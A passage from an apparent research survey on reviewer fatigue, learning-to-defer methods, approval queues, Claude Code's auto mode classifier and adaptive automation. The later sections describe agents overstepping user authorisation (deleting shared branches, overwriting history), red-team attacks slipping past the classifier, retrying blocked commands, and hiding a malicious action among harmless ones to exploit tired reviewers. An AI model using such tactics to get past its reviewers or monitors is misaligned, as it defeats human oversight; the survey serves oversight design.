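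| Simulated expert | FALCON, trained on this pattern | Best earlier method, trained on this pattern | FALCON, trained on varied patterns | Best earlier method, trained on varied patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 79.6 | 78.8 | 79.7 | 77.3 |
| Tires normally | 76.9 | 73.1 | 76.2 | 71.6 |
| Tires rapidly | 72.4 | 67.4 | 71.7 | 67.5 |

When every method was trained on the fatigue pattern it would be tested on, FALCON's lead grew from 0.8 points with a steady expert to 5.0 with one who tired rapidly, as expected if the gain comes from managing fatigue. Dividing the work between human and machine was no better than giving all of it to one of them when the expert was steady, but it beat either working alone when the expert tired.

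The researchers also gave one of the earlier methods a similar memory for the sequence of cases, but trained it in the usual way, without planning. The method improved when the expert got few cases but became worse when the expert got many, so memory alone doesn't explain FALCON's results.

These tests favour FALCON, because the simulated experts tired along the same kind of curve it had trained on. For a more realistic test, Zhang and colleagues used a published curve for radiologists reading mammograms, whose recall fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 readings in a row. FALCON again did best without retraining, but the expert was still simulated and was classifying images of colon tissue, not mammograms.

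### Using the expert's recent record

Mou and colleagues' method, EDA-L2D, uses a recurrent neural network to keep track of earlier cases instead of assuming a curve. For each new case, the network receives the image and whether the expert's most recent checked answer was right. The system learns about the expert's accuracy only from cases it defers, so when it handles a case itself, it reuses the last result it has. A simpler version doesn't track answers and instead learns a separate deferral score for each position in the session, such as the tenth image.

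Mou and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures of ten kinds of object. Their simulated experts followed the accuracy curves of three real crowd workers, chosen from the 18 described earlier whose accuracy dropped by more than 10 points. The table shows the share of images for which each system ended with the right answer, including those it deferred, averaged over 50-image sessions.

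| System | Worker who declined sharply | Worker with a brief lapse | Worker who declined gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores time | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate score for each position | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent network | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent network, no feedback on answers | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

The recurrent network scored 0.9 to 3.3 points higher than the system that ignored time. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered its accuracy by at most 0.36 points. The version that used only position in the session did about as well, so most of the gain came from learning when in a session each worker tended to do badly.

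The researchers then replaced the simulated answers with the 200 that each worker had given. The gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance. This test shows that the method can cope with people who, unlike the simulated experts, find some pictures harder than others. It is weaker evidence that the method can predict fatigue, because the researchers had calculated the training curves from these same 200 answers, which in effect taught the system when each worker would lapse. A stronger test would train the system on one session and replay another by the same person.

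In a second experiment, a simulated radiologist looked for 14 findings in chest X-rays. The measure was AUROC, the chance that the system scores a random image with a finding higher than a random image without it. The average rose from 0.792 for the system that ignored time to 0.836 for the recurrent network. For a simulated emergency department, the average rose from 0.774 to 0.806.

The size of these gains depends on how much the simulated radiologist's accuracy varied. Mou and colleagues first fitted the weekly pattern from the study of trainees' reports described earlier to the accuracy range of real radiologists, about 70 to 89 percent. They found that this variation was too small to change the decision to defer at any point in the week, so they exaggerated it until accuracy ranged from 50 to 100 percent. They describe the result as a stress test. The experiment shows that the system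 can follow large swings in accuracy, but it also suggests that ordinary fatigue may often be too mild for tracking to help.

### A fixed curve or an observed history

In FALCON, experts tire only from the cases the system refers to them. In EDA-L2D's tests, by contrast, the simulated experts get worse at the same rate however many cases they receive, so the system gains nothing by saving them for later cases.

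The better assumption depends on the job. A radiologist who reads scans all day will tire whether or not a particular program sends them any, so the time of day may predict their fatigue better. For someone who only answers a system's referrals, a count of referrals makes more sense. But even this person may lose focus while waiting, as Mackworth's observers did.

FALCON doesn't use information about whether the expert's answers were right. Its counter starts at zero even if the expert slept badly, and a run of mistakes doesn't change its plan. Mou and colleagues' network can respond to those mistakes. In one test, they lowered the simulated expert's accuracy by 15 points for five images, which had not happened in training. Feedback on answers added between 0.2 and 0.6 points during the drop, compared with 0.03 to 0.37 points when there was no drop.

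The network still did worse when the expert behaved unexpectedly. During the 15-point drop, its lead over the system that ignored time shrank from 3.3 to 2.4 points for the first worker, from 2.2 to 0.7 for the second and from 0.9 to 0.15 for the third. The researchers also made the sessions ten images longer than in training. When the third worker's accuracy was 10 points lower than expected on these extra images, the network did 1.6 points worse than the system that ignored time. It had learned a schedule that no longer applied, and feedback did not correct it quickly enough.

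A prescribed fatigue curve needs little data about the individual, which is useful when a new expert arrives. A record of the expert's past performance can show that they differ from the curve, but only after they have made some mistakes. A system could combine the two, as the hidden-state model described earlier does by predicting how an overseer will tire and correcting the prediction after each test. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (2026) applies a model of this family to forecasting with experts whose performance changes.

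### Several experts with limited time

If one expert is better than the classifier and all other experts at everything, the basic rule sends that person every case. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called DeCCaF. A model first estimates how likely each expert is to be right on each case. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, such as a day's work, without giving anyone more than they can handle.

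Suppose two fraud analysts each have time for one case. The stronger analyst has a 95 percent chance of being right on the first case and a 90 percent chance on the second, while the weaker one has chances of 90 and 60 percent. Assigning the cases in order gives the stronger analyst the first and the weaker one the second, for an average of 1.55 correct answers. Swapping the cases raises the average to 1.80.

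DeCCaF needs only one expert's answer for each past case, so it is easier to train than methods that need every expert's answer to every case. It can also weight mistakes by their cost. Missing a fraud, for example, usually costs more than rejecting an honest customer. Alves and colleagues tested it on bank account applications, using teams of nine simulated analysts, and it reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4 percent. In five of six scenarios, it did significantly better than an earlier method that assigned cases one by one and moved to the next-best analyst when an analyst's quota was full.

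DeCCaF's workload limits prevent an analyst from getting more work than they have time for, but its model assumes that an analyst's error rate stays constant as they work. If an analyst can take 100 cases, the model predicts that the hundredth will go as well as the first. Lower quotas could spread fatigue across a team, but someone would have to choose them in advance.

In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) let both the available experts and their accuracy change while the system is learning. After each case, the system finds out only whether the answer it used was right, not what the other experts would have said. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after a gambler who chooses between slot machines and sees only what the chosen machine pays.

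To keep learning about all its options, the system sometimes chooses one at random. In one version, the probability of a random choice at case t is the smaller of one half and 1/t^(1/3), which is 10 percent at the thousandth case and 1 percent at the millionth. Dang and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the system's average shortfall compared with the best fixed rule shrinks towards zero. The bound on that shortfall is ten times smaller after a million cases than after a thousand.

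They also tested a variant on 100,000 news stories covering four topics. Each of three simulated experts initially knew two topics and guessed on the others. Their knowledge gradually shifted (one went from knowing the first two topics to knowing the last two), and their availability changed too. The system kept choosing experts who were usually right on the stories it sent them.

This approach would need changes before it could manage a tiring person. Its random choices become rarer over time, which makes sense if there is less and less to learn, but a person's alertness changes every day. The random options also include the possible answers, so with four topics and three available experts, four out of seven random choices would be guesses at the topic. Such guesses do little harm with news stories, but a hospital could not allow them with diagnoses. A safer version would limit its random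 choices to which expert to ask.

### Noticing that an expert has recovered

All of these methods have been tested mostly on simulated experts. Mou and colleagues replayed real answers from three crowd workers, but the workers had finished long before the system existed, so its choices could not affect how tired they were. The simulated experts in the FALCON and EDA-L2D tests make mistakes at random, whether a case is easy or hard. Real fatigue may affect hard cases more. Hard cases may also be more tiring, but FALCON counts every case equally.

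FALCON's counter resets to zero before each session, as if the expert had slept, but never falls during a session, so FALCON treats an expert who comes back from lunch refreshed as still tired. EDA-L2D can learn to predict a recovery that comes at the same point in every session. If the timing varies, it can detect the recovery only from the expert's answers.

A system that has stopped deferring to an expert gets no new answers from the expert to learn from. Suppose a classifier is right 85 percent of the time, and an expert is right 95 percent of the time when rested and 70 percent when tired. After a break, the system estimates a 50 percent chance that the expert has recovered. The expert's expected accuracy is then 82.5 percent, which is below the classifier's, so the basic rule leaves every case with the classifier. If the expert has recovered, the system never receives the answers that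 would correct its estimate.

The remedy is to make some exploratory referrals, sending cases to the expert mainly to learn how reliable the expert is now. Suppose 100 cases remain and the system refers five of them. It can expect to lose about an eighth of a correct answer on those five. A rested expert would get all five right 77 percent of the time, and a tired one 17 percent. Five right answers would therefore raise the probability of recovery from 50 to 82 percent and the expert's expected accuracy to about 91 percent, so the system should start deferring again. If it does so only after five right answers, it can expect to gain about 2.5 correct answers on the other 95 cases, ignoring any new fatigue.

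Mou and colleagues suggest occasional referrals for this purpose. Alves and colleagues propose regularly giving each expert randomly selected cases, partly because people's behaviour may change and partly to keep evaluations fair to analysts who get the hardest cases. A minimum level of human use, like FALCON's, would also guarantee some referrals, but FALCON would not learn from the answers.

Exploratory referrals work only if the system finds out soon enough whether the answers were right. In medicine, confirmation may take weeks, by which time the expert's state has changed many times. In Mou and colleagues' tests, feedback for the worker who declined sharply was worth 0.36 points when it arrived immediately and 0.15 when it arrived only every ten images. Reversing 30 percent of the feedback at random did less harm than the delay, leaving it worth 0.27 points. A quick check that is sometimes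 wrong can therefore be more useful for tracking fatigue than a perfect one that arrives late.

Planted items avoid the delay, and a wrong answer to one does no harm, but they take up the expert's time without settling any real cases. Exploratory referrals settle real cases, but some may go to an expert who is still tired. Both add to the expert's workload, so checking too often could itself cause fatigue.

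## Limiting and timing requests for review

In many of the models described so far, answering requests tires people. A system that depends on people therefore has to decide how many requests to make, as well as which ones. It can also time its requests better or find other ways to check its actions.

### A reviewer with limited capacity

If reviewers never tired, escalating one more action to a person could only make an agent safer. Turan modelled a reviewer who does tire. Reliability stays at 1 up to a capacity of C reviews, then falls by 0.02 with each further review until it reaches 0.2:

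reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of actions the person has reviewed so far. When C is 25, reliability falls to 0.5 by the 50th review and reaches the floor at the 65th.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, of which 10 are dangerous and evenly spread. If the system escalates all 100, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25, misses an average of 40 percent of those in the next 40, and misses 80 percent of those in the last 35. About 44 percent of the dangerous actions get through. Now suppose the system escalates only the 40 actions it scores as riskiest, and these include 9 of the 10 dangerous ones. The reviewer has barely begun to tire by the end and misses about half a dangerous action on average. Counting the one that was never reviewed, about 15 percent of the dangerous actions get through.

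The table adds two other cut-offs, with assumed numbers of dangerous actions among those escalated.

| Actions escalated | Dangerous actions among them | Dangerous actions never reviewed | Dangerous actions the reviewer misses | Danger let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 30% |
| 40 | 9 | 1 | 0.5 | 15% |
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 20% |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 4.4 | 44% |

The benefit depends on how well the system ranks actions by risk. If its ranking were no better than chance, the 40 escalated actions would include only 4 of the 10 dangerous ones, and 62 percent of the dangerous actions would get through. Escalating 40 actions is better than escalating all of them only if those 40 include at least 6 of the dangerous ones.

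Turan applied the model to the 125 coding-agent actions described earlier, most of which a language model had scored for risk. The safest policy escalated 64 percent of actions when C was 10 or 25, and 72 percent when C was 50. When C was 25, that policy let through 42 percent of the danger, while escalating everything let through 57 percent. The best escalation rates are probably this high because Turan labelled two-thirds of the actions as needing approval or blocking. In ordinary work, where most actions are safe, the best rate could be much lower.

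These results follow from a curve that Turan assumed rather than fitted to data on people. Turan acknowledges this and proposes a study of real reviewers. The curve also starts at perfect reliability, whereas the testers in Anthropic's swapped-command study missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. It does not model recovery either, so a reviewer returns from an hour's break just as tired. FALCON, the method that saves an expert for later cases, also depends on an assumed curve.

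If reviewers tire in roughly this way, an attacker can exploit it by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, a system that escalated 88 percent of harmless actions let the malicious one through 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless actions. A system that escalated 26 percent of them reached that rate after about 100. These figures assume that both systems escalate the malicious action, which is less certain when a system escalates less.

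### Pacing the work

Turan's reviewer has no way to recover, but some models of people who supervise drones do include recovery. They use queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Savla and Frazzoli (2009), in *Maximally Stabilizing Task Release Control Policy for a Dynamical Queue*, describe an operator's recent workload by a number x between 0 and 1, which changes at the rate

dx/dt = (b − x) / τ

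where b is 1 while the operator is working and 0 while they are idle. The constant τ sets how long past work goes on affecting them. If τ is 30 minutes, an operator at 0.9 needs about 7.5 idle minutes to get down to 0.7.

The time each task takes depends on x. In an earlier experiment by the same group, the relationship was U-shaped, so people were slow both when they had little to do and when they had too much. This resembles the Yerkes–Dodson law in psychology, which holds that performance improves with mental arousal up to a point and then declines.

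Suppose an operator needs 2 minutes per task when busy half the time, 2.4 minutes when busy 70 percent of the time, and 5 minutes when working without a pause. They would finish 15, 17.5 and 12 tasks an hour respectively, so they get the most done with some idle time. If tasks arrive at 15 an hour and a busy spell forces the operator to work without a pause, the operator finishes only 12 an hour. The queue then grows, and the operator never gets the pause needed to speed up again.

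Savla and Frazzoli proposed releasing the next task only when x is at or below a threshold, even if the operator is free and tasks are waiting. They proved that, with the right threshold, no other rule can handle a higher arrival rate. The proof assumes identical tasks that arrive at regular intervals. Frazzoli and Savla (2012), in *A Dynamical Queue Approach to Intelligent Task Management for Human Operators*, found that an operator can sustain a higher rate when tasks vary in size, but described their evidence from real operators as preliminary.

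The model is a poor guide to approval prompts because it measures only speed. A reviewer who stops reading the requests answers them faster. A system that followed the model would count that speed as a sign that the reviewer was coping well and could take more requests.

Other models also account for the quality of the operator's work. In an example from *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (2010), an operator has 30 seconds for ten tasks, and the expected reward for spending t seconds on a task is 1/(1 + exp(5 − t)). Spending three seconds on each task gives a total expected reward of 1.2. The best policy is to drop six tasks and spend 7.5 seconds on each of the other four, which gives 3.7. If the tasks were safety reviews, the system would still need a rule for the six unreviewed actions, such as blocking them.

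*Queue & AI* (2026) gives a similar rule for a person who checks drafts written by an AI. The chance that a mistake escapes falls exponentially as the person spends longer on the draft, which leads to

best review time = ln(κ × K × π / θ) / κ

Here π is the chance that the draft contains a mistake, K is the loss from missing one, κ is how quickly checking finds mistakes, and θ is the loss from holding up the rest of the queue for a minute. If κ is 1, K is 100 and θ is 1, the person should spend 2.3 minutes checking a draft with a 10 percent chance of a mistake and 3.9 minutes on one with a 50 percent chance. Below 1 percent, the person should not check at all. If the queue gets longer and θ doubles, that cut-off rises to 2 percent and the checking time for the 10 percent draft falls to 1.6 minutes.

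Few of these models combine accuracy with fatigue. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) assumes that human quality is perfect and constant, and suggests that later work let accuracy fall as the backlog grows. *Structural Properties of Optimal Fidelity Selection Policies for Human-in-the-loop Queues* (2022) comes closer by modeling an operator who can do each task carefully or quickly, where careful work is better but slower and more tiring. Under certain conditions, the best policy again depends on a threshold.

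### When the answer comes too late

A request can also fail because nobody reaches it in time. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, applies the standard formulas for a queue with random arrivals. If one reviewer takes an average of 2 minutes per request, requests wait an average of 8 minutes when 24 arrive per hour and 18 minutes when 27 do. At 30 per hour, the queue grows without limit.

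*SARC* counts an escalation as ineffective if the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone could still undo the action. If no reviewer will be free within that time, the system must deny the action. This test is lenient because some requests wait longer than the average. At 24 requests an hour, the average wait is 8 minutes, but about 29 percent of requests would wait more than 10.

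In theory, a second reviewer sharing the same queue would cut the 18-minute wait to about 30 seconds. But in the experiments in *Humans Are Not Machines*, people worked more slowly when they shared one queue than when each had their own. In some conditions, they also slowed down when they couldn't see how long the queue was.

### Choosing the moment

The burden of a request depends partly on what it interrupts. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (1999), in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, proposed that a computer should alert its user only when this is positive:

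net value = (value of telling the person now) − (expected cost of interrupting)

The value of telling the person now is the harm done by each minute of delay, multiplied by the number of minutes until they would have looked anyway. The expected harm from interrupting is an average over the states of attention the person might be in. The model estimates those states from the person's calendar, the time of day, office sounds, and mouse and keyboard activity.

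Suppose each minute of delay loses half a point and the person will check their messages in 20 minutes anyway, so an alert now saves 10 points. An interruption loses 15 points if they are concentrating and 2 if they are not. If there is a 70 percent chance that they are concentrating, the expected loss from interrupting is 11.1 points, so the computer should wait. At 50 percent, the expected loss is 8.5 points, so it should send the alert.

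The same calculation can justify grouping messages. If three messages are worth 5 points each and sending an alert subtracts 8, none is worth sending alone. If one alert covering all three subtracts 11, it is worth sending, because the messages total 15. Horvitz and colleagues warn that adding the values can overestimate the benefit, because messages that arrive together may be about the same thing.

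People are often easier to interrupt at a natural breakpoint, such as after finishing a page or a file, when they have less to keep in mind. How much timing matters seems to depend on the work. *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (Banerjee, Silva and colleagues, 2018) reports that badly timed interruptions on a screen significantly reduced people's performance, but that studies of physical tasks found no noticeable loss. A pop-up can cover the work, whereas someone assembling parts can finish a step before responding. Approval prompts are closer to pop-ups. A system that waits for a breakpoint also needs a maximum delay, or someone who works without a pause would never get the question.

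### A robot that waits for a good time

A robot can look for signs that a person is free. Banerjee (2021), in *Facilitating Reliable Autonomy with Human-Robot Interaction*, used people's position, gaze and sound, and the objects near them. The objects help because someone drinking coffee in a lounge is probably easier to interrupt than someone there with a laptop.

Banerjee and colleagues tested such a robot with 42 people who built wooden structures, with breaks in between. The robot repeatedly came in to ask for help with its own building task. In one group, it interrupted at random times. In another, a classifier used the robot's camera to estimate whether the person was interruptible, and the robot approached once the result had been consistently positive for 2.5 seconds. In the third, a hidden human controller watched the video and decided when the robot should approach.

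| | Random timing | Classifier | Human controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests that came during a build | 41% | 32% | 4% |
| Median delay before the person began helping, if interrupted during a build | 48 s | 21 s | 12 s |
| Median requests ignored per person | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Rating of the robot's timing and consideration (out of 10) | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Better timing helped the robot more than it helped the people, who completed about the same number of tasks in all three groups. The classifier reduced requests during builds only about a quarter as much as the human controllers did. Its delay was shorter than with random timing, but the difference could be due to chance. The two human controllers also disagreed about when to make requests. One never interrupted a build, while the other sometimes interrupted people just as they were finishing.

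The robot counted a person resting on the couch as a good person to ask. That is sensible for one request, but Mackworth's observers recovered during a half-hour break from watching the clock. A system that saved all its questions for people's breaks could deprive them of the rest that keeps them reliable.

### Sending fewer requests

The simplest way to cut requests is to sort actions into risk tiers and ask a person to review only those in the highest tier. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends giving each check to the simplest mechanism that can do it. A fixed rule can catch an agent that writes outside its allowed folder. A language model can judge whether a plan for moving data includes a credible way to undo the move. People decide the remaining cases. Jarmak acknowledges that this ordering comes from one practitioner's account and that nobody has measured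 it independently.

There is better evidence for targeting review requests in general. Jarmak reports that Kale and colleagues (2025) tested ways to catch agents that misbehave covertly. Escalating selected cases to people raised the detection rate by about 15 percent compared with blanket oversight, when both wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless cases. At that error rate, a million harmless actions would still produce 10,000 false alarms, which may be too many for a busy system.

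Batching leaves every decision to a person but holds the decisions until a convenient time. Jarmak's own agents do routine work by themselves and put questions of judgement on a list that Jarmak reads in the morning. Jarmak has not measured whether this saves attention or lets more mistakes through.

A batch lets the reviewer start with the riskiest actions. In the capacity example, with the same ranking as in the table, a reviewer who went through all 100 actions in order of risk would let through only about 8 percent of the danger, compared with 15 percent from escalating 40 in the order they happened. But many actions can't wait until morning, and an agent that carries on in the meantime may build on a step that the reviewer later rejects. Jarmak therefore advises designers to specify what pauses while a question is open, and to reject out-of-date approvals.

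People can also review a plan instead of each step. One decision then covers many actions, before any of them has done damage. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than single commands, which suggests that they at least read the plans. But an agent's steps can go beyond the plan. In one case from Anthropic's internal records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a code project). The agent tried to delete copies on the shared server, when the user may have meant only those on their own machine. Approving a plan may also make people less careful afterwards. Jarmak cites a study of 20 programmers by Barke and colleagues, which found that people checked an AI's suggestions less thoroughly when they believed they already knew what to do.

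A system can also learn to predict a user's decisions. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which personal data an imaginary assistant should share in various situations. Their program predicted these choices with 85.1 percent accuracy by combining a person's earlier decisions with those of similar people. Without any earlier decisions from the person, accuracy was 66.9 percent, and decisions from one to four earlier queries raised it by 10.8 percent. When the program answered only if it was highly confident, accuracy rose to 94.4 percent, but the user would have to decide the remaining cases.

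This approach copies people's decisions, including their mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that participants often allowed too much or too little. The problem would be worse with approval prompts, where a program could be 97 percent accurate by always predicting "approve". To learn a person's judgement, the program would need decisions the person had made carefully.

### How auto mode works

Automatic review replaces the person for most decisions. Claude Code's auto mode combines it with risk tiers, and Anthropic describes the process as follows:

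1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has set. Auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code it likes.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. A fast first stage answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
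4. If the first stage flags an action, a second stage reasons about it at length and makes the final decision.
5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route instead of working around the block.
6. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode stops and returns to manual approval. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, the session ends.

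The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action. It also keeps malicious instructions in the files and pages from reaching the classifier. A separate program scans the files and pages and warns the agent if it finds something suspicious.

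The second stage makes auto mode less disruptive but also less strict. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 percent of the harmless ones, while the two stages together blocked 0.4 percent. But the second stage raised the miss rate on real cases of overstepping from 6.6 percent to the 17 percent mentioned earlier. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history.

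Anthropic has since added "hard denies" for actions such as sending private code or passwords elsewhere. The classifier is designed never to approve these, so to take such an action the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack the system. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, it missed 7 percent of Apollo's attacks, down from 12 percent.

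The system returns to manual approval by a person when there is a pattern of trouble. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4 percent of harmless actions, an agent doing only harmless things would collect twenty blocks after about 5,000 classified actions. Three false blocks in a row would be extremely rare if the errors were independent, but a classifier that misreads one command will probably misread similar ones.

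Allowing retries also gives a misbehaving agent several chances to get a dangerous command past the classifier. If each attempt independently had an 11 percent chance of succeeding, the rate found in the swapped-command study, at least one of three attempts would succeed 30 percent of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a classifier that blocks one version of a command will usually block the next.

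### Whether fewer requests remove the human check

All these methods except batching let some actions go ahead that a person would otherwise have had to approve. The objection is that if the automatic reviewer is wrong about one of these actions, nobody has a chance to refuse it.

One argument for automatic review is that asking a person to approve every command gives no protection if the person doesn't check the commands. Most testers in Anthropic's study approved the dangerous command. For people who click through prompts, automatic review replaces a very weak check with a stronger one.

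That reply does not apply to a reviewer who reads each command, so an organisation needs to know whether its reviewers do so before it removes any requests. Planted items, described earlier, can provide some evidence.

The case for fewer requests also assumes that people will examine the remaining ones more carefully. This is plausible, since people in the experiments on crying wolf responded to more alarms when a larger share were true. But Anthropic gives no figures on how well users judge requests after auto mode returns to manual approval. By then, users may have been doing something else for an hour and know little about what the agent has done. Jarmak, drawing on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on industrial control rooms, raises the longer-term worry that people who see only rare problems may lose their familiarity with normal operation and therefore their ability to recognise what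 is wrong.

Jarmak recommends that people also review a sample of the actions that the system did not flag. This keeps them in practice and can reveal what the automatic check misses, but finding rare misses takes a large sample. If one unflagged action in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who checks 500 at random has a 61 percent chance of seeing no dangerous ones. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one, the reviewer would have to check about 3,000 actions, and would still need to be alert enough to recognise the dangerous one.

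## Shifting control when the operator is tired or distracted

Adaptive automation moves work between a machine and its operator based on an estimate of how the operator is coping. It might take over a task when a pilot seems overloaded, or give one back when the pilot seems to be losing interest. Cars now use similar measurements to warn drivers who look away from the road. Auto mode in Claude Code, by contrast, returns decisions to a person after a run of blocked commands, regardless of how tired or distracted that person is.

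### How the loop works

An adaptive system measures the operator's state, compares the result with a threshold, reallocates the work and measures again. Each reallocation changes the operator's state, so control can pass back and forth even when the job stays the same.

Suppose a system averages an operator's engagement score over the last 40 seconds. It gives the operator manual control when the average is below 0.5 and automates the task when it is above. Doing the task raises engagement by 0.005 a second, and watching lowers it at the same rate. The average lags about 20 seconds behind, so when it falls to 0.5, the operator's engagement is already down to 0.4. The operator then takes over, but the average needs another 40 seconds to get back to 0.5. By then engagement has reached 0.6, and the system automates the task again. It keeps switching control this way every 40 seconds.

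Using two thresholds makes control switch less often. If the operator takes over when engagement falls below 0.45 and the machine takes over when it rises above 0.55, control switches every 60 seconds, but engagement swings further, between 0.35 and 0.65. Averaging over a shorter period would reduce the lag but make the system react to noise, such as that from a clenched jaw.

This loop uses negative feedback to counteract changes in engagement. A loop with positive feedback would automate the task when engagement fell and return it to the operator when engagement rose. A drowsy operator would have less to do and might become drowsier.

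### Switching control by brain activity

Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995), in *Biocybernetic system evaluates indices of operator engagement in automated task*, used the difference between the two loops to find which EEG formula best measures engagement. The loop should be stable under negative feedback and unstable under positive feedback if the formula is good, but reversing the feedback should make no difference if the formula is unrelated to engagement. They tested four candidates alongside three control formulas, and the best candidate was beta/(alpha + theta), the engagement index described earlier.

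*Functional Relationships Among Monitoring Performance* (Freeman, 1995) reports that the earlier study had only six participants and repeats it with 36 students. In manual mode, the students used a joystick to correct a drifting marker on a screen, and in automatic mode they only watched. The software updated the index every two seconds and switched modes according to whether the index was rising or falling. Each student did three 16-minute trials, alternating every four minutes between the two kinds of feedback.

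Freeman tested three formulas on 12 students each. Only beta/(alpha + theta) consistently produced more switches under negative feedback, as Pope's group had found. Tracking error averaged 11.07 under negative feedback, about 8 percent lower than the 12.03 under positive feedback.

Because of technical problems, the experiment had tracking data from only 18 students, six for each formula. The improvement did not differ significantly between formulas, although two of them had failed to control the switching as expected. The experiment therefore can't show that a better measure of engagement leads to better tracking. The rule also depended only on whether the index rose or fell, not on its level, so an operator whose index rose from 0.30 to 0.35 would lose the task even if they were still barely engaged.

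### Is it the help or the timing?

Switching control frequently might keep people alert no matter when it happens. Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, tested this by dividing 36 people into three groups. In the first group, each person's EEG controlled the switching. Each person in the second group got the same sequence of switches as someone in the first, regardless of their own EEG. The third group got random switches.

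The people whose own EEG controlled the switching made smaller tracking errors and reported a lower workload than either of the other groups. Since the second group had the same switches, the advantage seems to come from matching them to the person's state. However, the benefit may be limited to times when workload is very low or very high. *Application of Physiological Self-Regulation and Adaptive Task Allocation Techniques* (Prinzel, Pope and Freeman, 2001) cites a 1997 experiment in which adaptive switching significantly improved performance only at those extremes.

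In 2007, Glenn Wilson and Christopher Russell studied giving aid to operators of simulated uncrewed aircraft when physiological signals showed overload. Russell's earlier *Operator State Estimation for Adaptive Aiding in Uninhabited Combat Air Vehicles* reported that aid raised mission effectiveness by 67 percent on a similar system. That figure is weaker evidence about timing than the three-group comparison, because aid might raise scores whenever operators receive it.

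*Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* reports a test with 12 student air traffic controllers in which the system turned on its aids significantly more often during hard periods than easy ones. The EEG therefore followed the difficulty of the work, but a simple count of aircraft might have done so too. To justify the electrodes, the system would have to identify controllers who were struggling with traffic that others could handle.

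A system can also take over work when the operator performs poorly. In simulated army reconnaissance missions, people supervised several uncrewed vehicles, and automation took over some of the work when they noticed too few changes in the scene. They then noticed more changes and reported a lower workload than with no automation, and both benefits were larger than with automation that didn't adapt. Operators can also decide for themselves when to turn on the aid. In another simulation with several aircraft, people who did this performed slightly better in the first session than people whose physiological signals turned it on, but results with the physiological trigger improved in later sessions.

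### Two opposite errors

Taking work away helps an overloaded person but can make an underloaded one less attentive. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation to Prevent Out-Of-The-Loop Phenomenon in Air Traffic Controllers* reports that when the system was fully automated, controllers' vigilance fell steadily, they were more frustrated, and their minds wandered more. Automation that adapted when EEG showed a loss of vigilance counteracted the decline, though the paper describes this research as preliminary.

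The opposite error is to hand control to someone too tired to use it. A system that treated every drop in engagement as boredom would give control to a driver who was falling asleep. At 100 km/h, a car travels more than 400 metres during a 15-second microsleep.

The engagement index can't separate these cases by itself, because it can fall both when a rested person is bored and when an exhausted one is dozing off. A planner that treats the operator's state as hidden can weigh the two possibilities. Suppose the next part of a robot's mission has these chances of success:

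| Operator's state | Operator in control | Robot in control |
|---|---|---|
| Bored but rested | 95% | 85% |
| Exhausted | 60% | 85% |

If boredom and exhaustion are equally likely, the operator would succeed 77.5 percent of the time, so the robot should keep control. Handing over is better only if boredom is more than 71 percent likely. Knowing that the operator slept well and started work an hour ago could raise the probability that far.

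Changing control also lowers the chance of success, because the person needs time to work out what is happening. If each change lowers that chance by 5 percentage points, the robot should hand over only when the probability of boredom is above 86 percent, and take control back only when it is below 57 percent. Between those values, whoever has control should keep it. Accounting for the effect of each change gives the planner two thresholds, like those that slowed the oscillation earlier.

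These figures cover only the next part of the mission. A POMDP can also account for the chance that an idle operator will be less attentive later, when the robot needs help, which could justify handing over sooner. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance* describes a broadly similar system for search and rescue. It combined a running estimate of a person's attention with a probabilistic planner that divided authority between the person and the robots to keep the person making an effort.

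### Cars that monitor their drivers

Driver monitoring is the largest use of these measurements. The EU has required a distraction warning in new types of vehicle since July 2024 (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation*, 2023) and in all new cars and vans since 7 July 2026 (European Commission, *Safer cars, safer roads*, 2026). EU rules also require a separate drowsiness warning.

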